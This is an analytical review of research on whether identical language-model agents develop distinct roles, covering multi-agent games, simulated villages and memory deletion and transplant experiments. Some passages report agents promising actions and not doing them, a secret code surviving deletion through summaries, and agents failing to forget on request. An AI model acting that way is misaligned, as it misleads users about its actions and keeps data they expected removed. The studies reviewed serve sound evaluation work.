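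Those records do show stable roles, but Altera had instructed each agent to keep its subgoal unless it had none or had already accomplished it. A subgoal such as securing a food supply is never fully accomplished. In 20 minutes, an agent chose whether to keep its subgoal between 120 and 240 times. If it followed the instruction 99 times out of 100, a subgoal would last for 100 choices on average, or 8 to 17 minutes. A role could therefore persist for most of a run even if the agent had no deeper commitment to it. Altera used this instruction in every type of village it compared.

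The comparison without the module does show that agents need to know about one another to divide up the work. Without that knowledge, 30 agents receive almost the same prompt and tend to give the same answer, whereas an agent that reads about several farmers has a reason to go mining. Takata's group has also tested identical agents in the El Farol problem, a game in which this incentive to differ is explicit. It is less clear why roles also became unstable without the module. Perhaps agents had kept their jobs partly because they could see that the other jobs were taken.

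GPT-4o's labels add some uncertainty. GPT-4o gave the label "engineer" to an agent that repeatedly planned an automated farm. The researchers acknowledge that "farmer" would have been just as correct, and that one of the explorers could have been labeled a curator. Their chart of actions also includes builders, although the prompt told the agents not to become builders. The measured entropy will be too high if the labels split one occupation into two.

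#### Whether the agents did their jobs

The agents mostly acted according to their roles. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, fishers crafted rods and boats, guards crafted fences, and artists picked flowers. Altera's researchers conclude that roles strongly determined actions. This was worth checking because agents in such games often say they will do one thing and then do another. In the researchers' example, an agent might promise someone a pickaxe and then wander off to explore.

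The chart may overstate how closely actions matched roles. The researchers rescaled the action counts within each role and across roles so that very common actions wouldn't hide rare ones. If a single guard crafted an iron pickaxe and nobody else did, guards would account for 100 percent of that action. The roles and actions also both came from the agents' subgoals, since each agent could see its subgoal when it decided what to do. The result shows that agents carried out their stated plans, but not whether they would have made the same plans in another village.

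A better test is to count what agents do, which can reveal differences without requiring a model to interpret their goals. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) illustrates this, although its agents were not copies, since the researchers trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each one. Seven agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Three agents collected 57 to 60 apples each, three collected none because they cleaned, and one hardly moved.

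The same researchers also tested whether a division of labor persisted when the agents were separated. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, one agent chose to load onions about 69 percent of the time, while its partner chose to wait 72 percent of the time. When the researchers put each agent in that kitchen alone, one delivered four meals and the other delivered two. Both could do the whole job, and the uneven split appeared only when they were together.

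Altera could have tested its farmers in a similar way, by moving one to an empty village and deleting its current subgoal. If the agent went back to farming more often than a fresh copy did, its memory would have preserved something like an occupation. If it behaved like a fresh copy, its role had depended only on its old subgoal and the agents around it.

### A division of labor built into the rules

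A simulator can also record an agent's history as numbers. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents to test a theory of Chinese rural society by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds, with five runs per condition. In the symmetric condition, every agent began with a skill level of 2 for each good. In the complementary condition, each group of six agents began with a skill level of 4 for one good and 1 for the other two.

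The agents differed even when their skills were equal. Twelve belonged to one of two families, and six had no family. Each agent had its own randomly drawn tastes for the three goods, which it could read in its prompt, and its own degree of moral strictness.

In every round, the agents formed communities, made speeches and proposed how to divide the work. Each agent then decided what share of its labor to spend on each good. The community pooled its output and shared it out according to tastes. The simulator then raised each agent's skill at making each good by the share of labor it had just spent on that good, so an agent that spent half its labor on one good gained 0.5 in that skill.

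Ji and colleagues measure specialization with a lock-in score. It is the cosine of the angle between an agent's tastes p and its skills s, averaged over all agents:

lock-in = (p · s) / (|p| |s|)

A score of 1 means an agent's skills are in exactly the same proportions as its tastes. The score rose quickly and leveled off at 0.972 with symmetric skills and 0.985 with complementary skills. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that a stable division of labor emerged without central coordination.

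#### Where the score starts

The lock-in score compares an agent only with itself. It also starts high. An agent with tastes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and skills of 2, 2 and 2 has a lock-in of 0.85 before it has done any work. Averaged over all possible tastes, the starting value is about 0.84 with symmetric skills and about 0.68 with complementary skills.

If this agent ignores all speeches and proposals and divides its labor 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every round, its skills after 30 rounds are 20, 11 and 5, and its lock-in score is 0.997. Neither negotiation nor a language model is needed to produce this result. If the agent split its labor evenly, its skills would be 12, 12 and 12, and its score would stay at 0.85.

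The table sets the reported final scores beside the calculated starting values. The last row is a calculation throughout.

| Agents | Expected at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, symmetric skills | 0.84 | 0.972 |
| DeepSeek-V3, complementary skills | 0.68 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek-V3, symmetric skills, no social modules | 0.84 | 0.979 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, symmetric skills | 0.84 | 0.833 |
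| Fixed rule: labor always follows tastes | 0.84 | above 0.99 |

The third row comes from a version in which Ji and colleagues removed the modules for emotion, moral judgment and social identity. Lock-in did not fall, and they conclude that stable specialization is largely native to language models. The Gemini result is evidence against this. Its agents finished almost exactly where equal skills and random tastes would put them at the start, as if they had divided their labor about evenly throughout the run. The language model seems to determine whether agents follow the tastes in their prompts. DeepSeek's agents mostly did, and the learning rule turned that choice into skills.

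Ji and colleagues also report a GPT-4o-mini version. Its lock-in scores and several other results match DeepSeek's to the third decimal, both with and without the social modules. Two different models are unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures probably contain a copying error and can't count as a replication.

The leveling off is also partly arithmetic. An agent's skills add up to 6 at the start and grow by 1 each round, so the first round's labor makes up a seventh of the new total and the thirtieth round's only a thirty-sixth. Changes therefore shrink over time whatever the agents do, much as new notes count for less in Pólya's urn. When explaining their choice of measure, Ji and colleagues define lock-in differently, as the match between an agent's labor and its skills. The learning rule raises this measure too, because repeating any division of labor brings the agent's skills closer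 to it. An agent with equal skills and evenly divided labor would score a perfect 1 without having specialized.

The agents developed different skills because they had different tastes, which Ji and colleagues had assigned at random before the first round. To test whether a shared history can create specialists, an experimenter could start all 18 agents with the same tastes and skills. If their skills still became different, chance events early in the simulation would be a likely cause.

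The findings on authority have a similar gap. In this study, an agent has authority if other agents' labor closely follows its proposals. Authority remained unequal to the end of the run, but Ji and colleagues show this only for the overall distribution, which would look the same if different agents took turns at the top. The number of proposals an agent made was by far the best predictor of its authority. Part of that link is automatic, because the formula gives zero authority to any agent that proposes nothing to others.

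### Feedback without a language model

Feedback between experience and behavior can make identical agents diverge, even in a purely numerical simulation. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) describes such a simulation with five agents, each in one of four states: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. A table of probabilities determines which state comes next. Each agent also has a set of needs that starts the same for all five and drifts at random, independently of the other agents' needs.

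At every step, the program scores how well the agent's current state fits its needs, using r = fit − 0.80 + noise. The agent's preference for that state then changes by 0.05 × tanh(2r), which keeps any one change below 0.05 in either direction. A good fit makes the state more likely to return, which gives the preference more chances to grow.

After 600 steps, each agent usually had one strongly dominant state. Liu measures this dominance on a scale from 0, where all next states are equally likely, to 1, where the next state is certain. The average across 30 runs rose from 0.25 to 0.84. The distance between the agents' probability tables rose from 0.03 to 1.91. In a control group, the program calculated the same feedback but never applied it, and the distance stayed at zero.

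Liu reports very small p-values for this contrast, but the control group's tables could not change by design, so the p-values show only that a quantity that could change differed from one that could not. The comparison also does not establish why the agents diverged. Each had its own random drift, and therefore its own experiences, from the first step. A control in which all five agents shared one drift would show how far chance events and feedback can separate agents that live through the same things. Liu varied the strength of the feedback but did not test a shared drift.

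At step 300 of the simulation, Liu reversed the feedback for each agent's favorite state, so that being in it now weakened the preference. All 150 agents across the 30 runs switched to another dominant state, in a median of 152 steps. The share of time they spent in the old state fell from 94 to 6 percent. A trait can thus be very stable for hundreds of steps and still depend on continued reward. This test would be worth repeating in studies of real agents. Altera, for example, could have made farming useless in its village halfway through.

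Liu used a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, only after the numerical run was over. The model received each agent's finished profile, which included its dominant state, trait scores and history of changes, along with the group's averages, and answered interview questions in the first person. On average, two agents' answers shared 27 percent of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39 percent in the control group. In a group discussion about whether to move to a richer but riskier area, the least popular agent received 77 percent of the votes for "least agreed with", compared with 33 percent in the control group.

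Liu takes this as evidence that agents' internal differences show up as distinct voices and social roles. But the model received five different profiles in one condition and five nearly identical ones in the other, so it was following a persona prompt. The contrast may also be exaggerated. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) found that agents with fixed profiles differ too little within social groups and too much between them. An agent whose profile labels it impulsive may act out a stereotype of impulsiveness.

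Liu has also designed an experiment to test the idea with language-model agents. Five identical agents would interact for at least 500 steps while five others ran in isolation. In some groups, an agent's reflections would change its probability table, and in others they would remain as text. Every 50 steps, the agents would describe themselves and how they differ from the rest. So far, Liu has published results only from the numerical version and from the interviews and discussions based on its profiles.

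## Games in which copies must choose different roles

Suppose two copies on the returns desk face two tasks each morning, damage claims and courier complaints. They choose at the same time and cannot talk. Both earn 1 point if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game. Altera's Minecraft villagers had some reason to divide up the work, but in this game the whole reward depends on it.

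If each copy independently picks damage claims with probability p, they choose different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when both always pick the same task, and its maximum is 1/2, when each copy is equally likely to pick either task.

Separate memories don't help the copies choose different tasks at first. After a collision, both remember choosing the same task and failing, so the same rule gives them the same next choice. Once they succeed, their memories differ, because one copy remembers handling damage claims and the other remembers handling couriers. If each repeats the task that worked, a division of labor that began by chance becomes permanent.

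| Rule that both copies follow | Result |
|---|---|
| Always choose the favorite task | They collide every time |
| Flip a coin every morning | They succeed half the time and have no roles |
| Switch tasks every morning | They collide forever if they started on the same task, and take turns if they didn't |
| Flip a coin until the first success, then repeat that task | They settle into permanent roles, after two mornings on average |
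| Copy 1 takes damage claims and copy 2 takes couriers | They have permanent roles from the first morning |

The copies' roles come from experience only under the coin-then-repeat rule. There, as in the urn model of the returns desk, an early chance event determines which copy takes which role, but the roles settle much faster because the copies are rewarded for keeping them. Under the last rule, each copy's number determines its role, regardless of its history.

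### Knowing that the other player is a copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games, so no copy had any history. Each copy knew that the other player ran on the same model, and it stated a probability for each action. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A score of 0 matches the equilibrium, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. In the two-task game, each copy chooses by a fair coin flip in the benchmark equilibrium, so a score of −0.5 means that the copies choose different tasks 25 percent of the time.

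Anti-coordination was the hardest game. Several open-weight models, such as Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, although they scored above zero when the game rewarded matching. In the two-task game, two copies would score −0.5 if each chose the same favorite task about 85 percent of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that identical reasoning helps copies settle on the same action but gives them no way to choose different ones.

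The two commercial models in the test did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 at anti-coordination. In the two-task game, copies that use the same probabilities can score at most 0, so something must have distinguished the copies. The researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which is enough for a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action". However, the researchers write in their discussion that the copies had no player number to break the tie, so it isn't clear what the successful models used.

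### The symmetry trap

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies can coordinate when they can try again after a collision. Two agents running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as colored balls, and could not communicate. An agent could collect a "competitive" target only if the other agent chose something else, while a "cooperative" target required both to choose it at once.

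Yuan and colleagues describe a symmetry trap in which copies collide on the targets they should divide (competitive targets), while the usual ways of making them act differently also split them up on the targets they should take together. At temperature 0, agents labeled Leader and Follower never collected all the competitive targets in time. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't assign them targets, so both agents reasoned their way to the same one. After colliding, they changed their minds in the same way and collided again.

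A higher temperature separated the agents on some steps but not reliably, and it made them worse at cooperative targets. Random choice can work for competitive targets if the agents choose evenly among the remaining ones. Two such agents would pick the same one with probability 1/8 on the first step and 1/2 when only two targets were left, but they would still finish within ten steps about 98 percent of the time. A language model with a strong favorite doesn't choose evenly, even at a high temperature. Choosing evenly would also be useless for cooperative targets, where the agents have to match eight times in ten steps.

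Agents can also predict their partner's next choice and respond to it. Those that did completed 72.7 percent of the competitive episodes, compared with 40.7 percent for agents that only reasoned about the scene. But an agent that simulates a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. The predictions were right only about a third of the time, and they did not improve once the agents could see each other's earlier choices.

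Yuan and colleagues' own method is a set of instructions that every agent follows before it acts:

1. Decide whether the roles and the scene already divide the work.
2. Decide whether each target needs several agents at once, only one agent, or several stages in turn.
3. Work out a division of labor for the whole team, and take the part that belongs to one's own role.

With eight competitive balls, for example, both agents might put the colors in the same order, and then the Leader takes the first ball and the Follower takes the second. For a cooperative ball, both take the first. The success rate across competitive, cooperative and mixed episodes was 99.6 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for the agents that predicted each other. In GovSim, a test in which five agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, the total harvest rose from 207 to 400 units.

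This success depended on the labels. When both agents had the same role description, the method completed only 0.7 percent of competitive episodes at temperature 0 and 12.7 percent at the usual temperature of 0.7. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised these rates to 92.7 and 99.3 percent. Hiding the partner's past choices made no significant difference. The agents coordinated by following the last rule in the table rather than by becoming different through experience, so swapping their labels would presumably swap their roles at once.

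Yuan and colleagues also found that a small difference in context can accidentally lead copies to make different choices. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, the success rate of agents that simply reasoned about the scene rose from 40.7 to 94.7 percent on competitive episodes and fell from 96.7 percent to zero on cooperative ones. Separate memories could similarly help copies divide work but make it harder for them to agree.

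### Copies that switch in step

Agents can use their history consistently without developing roles. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of copies played ten rounds of Snowdrift, a game in which each player does best by choosing the opposite of its partner. Each player earns 3 points if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. If they differ, the player who chose B earns 5 and the other earns 1. Before each round, the agents could read all earlier choices and payoffs.

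In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B copies, both copies switched between A and B after every round. Copies of Granite 3.3 8B did so in 526 of 599 pairs. In 88 percent of the Qwen pairs and 80 percent of the Granite pairs, both copies chose A in one round and both chose B in the next. This earned each copy an average of 1.5 points per round, whereas taking turns would have earned 3.

An agent with no memory can't switch more than half the time on average, so these agents must have been responding to their history. But the response was probably a default tendency of the model rather than a strategy for this game, because Qwen pairs alternated just as regularly in Harmony, a game where A is always the better choice. If two agents always switch, their first choices determine whether they take turns or collide for the rest of the game.

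Lorè and colleagues also let the agents exchange a one-sentence message before each choice. In Snowdrift, this lowered the rate of switching by an average of 52 percentage points across four models. The messages led both copies to choose A round after round more often. That scores reasonably well in Snowdrift, but in the two-task game the copies would collide every round.

These are small models, but van Duijn and colleagues describe a related failure in GPT-4, now an old model. In a repeated game where players want to make the same choice but have different favorites, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, while people typically learn to take turns.

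### Private notes on an odd ring

Copies can also use notes to escape repeated collisions. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11. Each agent repeatedly chose one of two colors and tried to differ from both neighbors. A ring with an odd number of agents always has at least one clash. If every agent starts with the same color and switches to avoid its neighbors, they all clash again in the next round.

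Each agent saw its own and its neighbors' past colors, plus a private note it had written in the previous round. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 first wrote in their notes that they should avoid their neighbors' colors. After several failed rounds, they added that an agent in a clash should wait one turn before switching. In one ring of five, three agents had begun to hold their colors by the third step while the other two kept switching, and only one clash remained a step later.

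Waiting solved the problem because only some of the agents did it. If all five had waited, their colors would have stayed the same. So the agents briefly took different roles, probably because of chance differences in what they had written.

Parsaee and colleagues measured how close the rings stayed to the minimum number of clashes, averaged over fifteen steps. A score of 0 means no improvement on the start, and 100 means the minimum throughout. The o3 agents scored between 58 and 73, and agents running on the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano scored below 5. A simple program that reconsidered each color with a probability of 0.3 did better than both, scoring between 75 and 83. On the smallest ring, agents can often reach the minimum by chance, because six of the eight possible colorings have only one clash.

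How much the notes contributed is unclear, because every condition included them and the agents could also read the full history of colors. The best evidence comes from a small follow-up. Agents running on o3-mini had consistently failed on the ring of three, but they escaped the loop in two of three trials when the researchers gave them the final notes from a successful o3 run. The notes seem to have contained a usable strategy, which is closer to shared know-how than to a role because any agent can follow the advice to wait.

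The o3 agents almost never increased the number of clashes, but they may not have settled into roles. One clash can move around a ring as agents change color, without changing the total, so the score doesn't measure whether any agent kept its color.

### A bar with limited room

The El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, is an anti-coordination game with many players. Everyone wants to go to the bar unless it is too full. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that identical agents struggle with a closely related game because, if they all predict attendance in the same way, they fall into cycles or leave places unused.

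Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, put 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents started with no memories but had different names and positions. On each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move, send a message to nearby agents and write itself a note of up to 280 characters. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 agents were inside. The prompt included no goal or points, so the agents had less reason to differ than the players in the other games.

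Attendance settled slightly above the limit in all ten runs. Some agents stayed outside until the last step, and in one run Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar, saying it wanted to make room for others. Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents developed distinct social roles.

The evidence that individual roles persisted is thin. Attendance can stay the same while different agents go in and out, and the researchers don't compare how much time each agent spent inside with what chance would produce. Agent 18 is only one example from one run. The researchers also found three kinds of message (invitations, plans to wait and enthusiasm about the bar), but the same agent wrote all three at different times, which they describe as adapting to the situation rather than having a fixed role.

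One result suggests that experience mattered. When the bar first became crowded, the agents that stayed for the next 50 steps had been inside longer than those that left. Notes about good times at the bar may have encouraged them to stay. But recent arrivals were also more likely to be near the edge, where one step could take them out.

The behavior of the agents outside is harder to interpret. They stayed where they were in 81 percent of their actions when the bar was crowded and in only 39 percent when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for room. However, the agents outside were not told whether the bar was crowded and could not exchange messages with anyone inside, so they could find out only from an agent that had left. They may instead have stayed to be with other agents. The bar was empty early in each run, and by the time it filled up, many of the agents outside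 had formed groups.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) used explicit rewards. Three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to request a limited resource, after seeing the total demand in the last five to ten rounds and their own results. With four agents and room for two, larger models exceeded the limit in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by coin flip would exceed it in 31 percent. Mori and Johnson attribute the excess demand to similar reasoning about a shared history. Every agent sees the same record of total demand, which tends to push them all in the same direction.

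They also sorted 154 agents into three types by their average behavior. The largest group made a request in about 85 percent of rounds, and the most cautious group in 20 percent. These differences are large, but the agents had been assigned personalities, so we can't infer how far identical agents would have separated. Of the agents with an optimistic persona, 73 percent ended up in the group that made the most requests, and 58 percent of the risk-averse agents ended up in the group that made the fewest.

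### Does the history hold the role?

Repeated play can produce roles only if chance separates the copies once, each copy remembers its own part, and each keeps doing what worked. The Snowdrift agents remembered their choices but kept switching. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports behavior closer to this pattern. Its agents, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, tended to keep a successful combination of actions indefinitely once they had found it. The researchers mention this to explain why they started every game with a failure, and they do not test whether the agents kept the combination because of their histories.

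Other experiments vary memory in games about cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) changes how many past rounds agents can see, and *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) includes agents with no history. These games test whether agents cooperate or exploit each other, so they don't show whether agents would maintain a division of labor after losing their memory.

The two-task game would be a clear test of whether roles depend on the copies' histories or on their names or numbers. Many pairs would play until each copy had a settled task. The experimenter would then save their states and continue from them with both histories erased or exchanged. If the roles depend only on history, erasing both histories should bring back the original division in half the pairs, by chance, and exchanging them should reverse it in nearly all. If the roles depend on names or numbers,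 the original division should return every time. The experimenter could also offer each pair two unfamiliar tasks. A copy that had only learned to handle couriers would have no reason to prefer either task, but one that had learned to let its partner choose first might keep doing so.

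## Swapping and erasing memories

Erasing everything that sets two copies apart would make them alike again, which can be shown without an experiment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that when a model's weights are frozen, new information can reach it only through its input. Two copies with the same input therefore have the same probabilities for what they write next, whatever happened to them before. Their next replies may differ by chance, but neither copy is more likely than the other to be lenient or to ask for photographs.

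The argument holds only if the whole input is the same, including the persona prompt, the notes, the conversation, any saved scripts and the output of the copy's tools. Testing a full reset would only show whether the experimenter had found every place where a difference could be stored. Partial resets are more informative because they can show which part of an agent's state holds a difference and how much of it remains when the other parts are reset.

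A partial reset can sometimes make two copies fully alike. *KVMem* (2026) explains how this can happen when summaries replace the copies' histories. A summary C(H) leaves out part of the history H, so two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose two copies handle returns for a week, one for dishonest customers and the other for honest ones, but both summaries record only that the agent closed forty cases. Once the summaries replace the histories, the difference between the two weeks can no longer affect how the copies behave.

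### Deleting and replacing memories

The simplest test is to delete one item from an agent's memory and see what changes. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept memory files. One goal in later tests was to build as many towers as possible. The world held only enough blocks for two, but agents could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, and its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on three other goals did not change.

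The edit removed knowledge of a technique that almost all thirteen agents had discovered, so that knowledge was not what made them different from one another. The finding that nothing else changed is also less certain than the drop in towers. The researchers compared two groups of five runs, using a test that reaches the usual significance level only if one group has the higher value in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings, so it would miss a small side effect.

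Deleting the record of an event may leave its effects in place. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents that ran on the same model and differed in one experience. One agent received a secret code, and its memory was condensed into a summary before the researchers deleted the original message. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message. When asked for the code, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had received it gave it in about two thirds of cases, while those that had not received it never did.

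The code survived because the summary repeated the stored messages word for word. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message, no agent recovered the code in the settings they tested. In another experiment, the memory held a code only as three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 percent of cases. An experimenter therefore can't remove an experience from a copy just by searching its memory for the original sentence.

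Asking the agent itself to forget rarely works. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), no combination of model and memory system fully carried out more than 1.5 percent of such requests. Three memory systems scored above 87 out of 100 for retaining information but below 25 for forgetting it. Another system, LangMem, forgot more when it ran with GPT-5.6 Luna but also lost much of what it should have kept.

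Researchers can also replace memories, which keeps the amount of text about the same. *The Memory Curse* includes such a test with pairs of agents playing a trust game. Each agent always saw 80 past rounds, but the researchers replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 87.9 percent of the time when most of the real history was replaced, but only 11.6 percent when the latest 40 rounds were real. Since the history was the same length in both cases, the agents must have been responding to its content.

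### Measuring a transplant

A transplant gives one agent another agent's memory, state or persona prompt. The donor-likeness index measures how far the recipient then moves toward the donor:

donor-likeness = (T − R) / (D − R)

Here R is the recipient's score before the transplant, T is its score afterward, and D is the donor's score. If a recipient approved 60 percent of claims before the transplant and 75 percent afterward, and the donor approves 80 percent, the index is 15/20, or 0.75. A negative index means the recipient moved away from the donor, and an index above 1 means it moved past the donor.

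If two copies have the same persona prompt, transplanting the complete state from one to the other gives the recipient the same input as the donor. The index must then be 1, apart from chance and differences in their surroundings. Useful experiments on such copies would therefore move only part of the state, such as the notes without the conversation.

The index is very noisy when the donor and recipient are similar. If each of the three scores has a standard error of s, an index near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.2s / |D − R|. Suppose two returns agents differ in average leniency by 0.2. If each average comes from 100 claims, s is 0.08, as in the earlier leniency example. The index then has a standard error of about 0.5, which makes it almost useless. With 1,600 claims per average, the index's standard error falls to about 0.12.

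### Transplanting an authoritarian agent's memories

Alisch and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an extreme donor, a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona that they added to one of their simulated worlds. At saved checkpoints, they gave its memory store to an ordinary agent, which kept its own persona prompt. They also paired the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memories. All the agents then answered 40 personality tasks outside the running world, and the researchers computed 105 measures from the answers.

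The results are distances from the center of the ordinary population, with 1 marking the authoritarian agent's farthest point. In the first pair, the population was at 0.18 on average, the donor at about 0.88 and the ordinary agent with authoritarian memories at 0.66. The index is therefore (0.66 − 0.18) / (0.88 − 0.18), or about 0.69. The researchers repeated the experiment with nineteen more ordinary agents. The averages over all twenty pairs were:

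| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues report that each transplant moved an ordinary agent about 60 percent of the way to the donor. The averages in the table give an index of 0.59 for memory and 0.53 for the persona prompt. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the difference was small. Ordinary memories also moved the authoritarian agent toward the population, with an index of 0.47.

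An agent's distance from the center doesn't show which way it has moved. An agent confused by memories that contradict its persona might also give unusual answers and end up far from the center. But in a plot of the answers' two main dimensions, the recipients lie between the population and the donor, so confusion is probably not the main explanation.

A bigger problem is that the authoritarian agent wrote its own memories. It chose what to record and how to phrase it, so its notes may restate much of its persona prompt. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge this link between memory and persona, but they still conclude that experience alone can change an agent's measured behavior. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a memory store can transfer a character to an agent with a different persona prompt. It can't show that experience created the character, because the donor was authoritarian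 before it had any experiences.

The bottom left cell of the table is this experiment's closest comparison of copies. Its twenty agents had the same model and authoritarian persona prompt, but each had the memories of a different ordinary agent. Their distances had a standard deviation of 0.075, about a tenth of the gap between the population and the donor. The twenty agents with different personas and the same authoritarian memory varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.043. Alisch and colleagues conclude that an agent's memory matters more than its persona. But agents with twenty different personas wrote the twenty memories, so copies that had written their own notes under one persona would probably differ less than these agents did.

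All twenty pairs also shared the same donor, world and model. A donor with a milder persona, or one whose notes contained only facts, might have had much less effect.

### Swaps inside a running world

An agent's answers to personality tasks might change without any change in what it does. Alisch and colleagues therefore swapped the memory stores and conversation histories of the first pair and restarted the world from its final state. Each agent kept its persona prompt, and the simulation ran for another 24 hours. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting before the original run ended, so the other agent received the memories and conversation history of an agent that had gone silent.

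| Persona | Memory and conversation | Actions | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary (no swap) | 49 | 52 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian (no swap) | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent stopped talking immediately. It still wrote down its reasoning, and in all 45 turns the wording was closer to the donor's than to its own from the run without a swap. The authoritarian agent's reasoning moved toward its donor's in all 43 turns.

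Alisch and colleagues conclude that live behavior followed the transplanted state rather than the persona prompt. This fits the ordinary agent, whose donor-likeness index for actions was 1, but not the authoritarian agent, whose index was only 4/49, or 0.08. An agent may easily continue a state full of turns that ended without action, but may need a persona that gives it some reason to act if it is to continue an active state. This is only a guess, since there was one pair and one day per condition.

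A second pair shows more clearly how an agent's state and its surroundings can influence its behavior in different ways. Leonard mainly talked to Mary, and Jacquelynn to Lakesha. In the run without a swap, Jacquelynn's account sent 53 messages to particular agents, all to Lakesha. After the researchers swapped Leonard's and Jacquelynn's states, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 such messages, of which 37 percent went to Leonard's former partners and 10 percent to Lakesha.

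Leonard's account, now with Jacquelynn's state, still wrote only to Mary, whose posts kept arriving because the account followed her. But it now replied in private messages, as Jacquelynn would have, rather than in public posts. Mary sent no more messages to Leonard's account, which received 574 from her in the run without a swap. She sent 30 to Jacquelynn's account instead. Alisch and colleagues interpret this as the relationship following the state. The relationship does seem to have started to shift, but 30 messages is a small fraction of 574.

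They also averaged the donor-likeness index over the agents in these swaps and added a run in which Leonard and Jacquelynn exchanged only their persona prompts.

| Behavior | Swap of memory and conversation | Swap of persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages rather than posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of reasoning before an action | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Expressed traits | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
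| Number of reads | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The state determined how the agents communicated and much of what they wrote in their reasoning, while swapping either the state or the persona could change how active they were. Swapping states shifted the agents' choice of partners only partway, with an index of 0.32. These averages come from four agents for the state swaps and two for the persona swaps, and some measures were undefined for some agents. One recipient sent so many more messages than its donor that its index was 4.7.

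The live swaps moved the conversation history as well as the memory store. An agent in this world can have up to 65,536 tokens in its context, so recent conversation may have had more effect than the stored notes. Moving each separately would show whether the notes alone could produce the same change in behavior. This matters for lasting divergence because an ordinary context reset deletes the conversation but leaves the notes.

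### When the persona prompt disappears

The persona prompt had little effect in the first live swap, but an accident with another agent shows that losing it can matter a great deal. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an assistant called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic checks known as heartbeats, the assistant told its user that Paul was someone else. The harness had supplied the persona prompt at the start of the session but left it out of every later turn, though the conversation history was intact.

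Fraile Navarro recreated this partial reset in 40 sessions, each with between one and fifteen heartbeats before a message from the user. In 37 sessions, the agent visibly failed to behave as Paul in some way. It had no such failures in 20 sessions with the prompt in place. Fifteen heartbeats did no more damage than one, so the problem did not build up gradually. Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

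Conversation could sometimes maintain the persona without the prompt. When a conversation with plenty of material about Paul replaced the heartbeats, there were no visible failures in 20 sessions. But an agent can seem normal even when its persona has changed. In a related test where the user's message did not mention Paul by name, all ten agents replied normally but said they were Claude when asked directly who they were.

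Copies with different personas may therefore return to the same default disposition if they lose their prompts, at least until something in the conversation makes them differ again. The prompt might have mattered less in the live swaps of Alisch and colleagues because their agents had accumulated days of text in the donor's voice. But the two experiments used different models, and Fraile Navarro tested only one persona.

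### Habits in inherited histories

An agent's history can also pass on working habits unrelated to a persona. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of linked tasks, then handed them partway through to a second model, which received the first model's history. In the shopping tasks, an agent bought six compatible products within a shared budget. The researchers compared the handover with a run in which the second model had done all the work itself.

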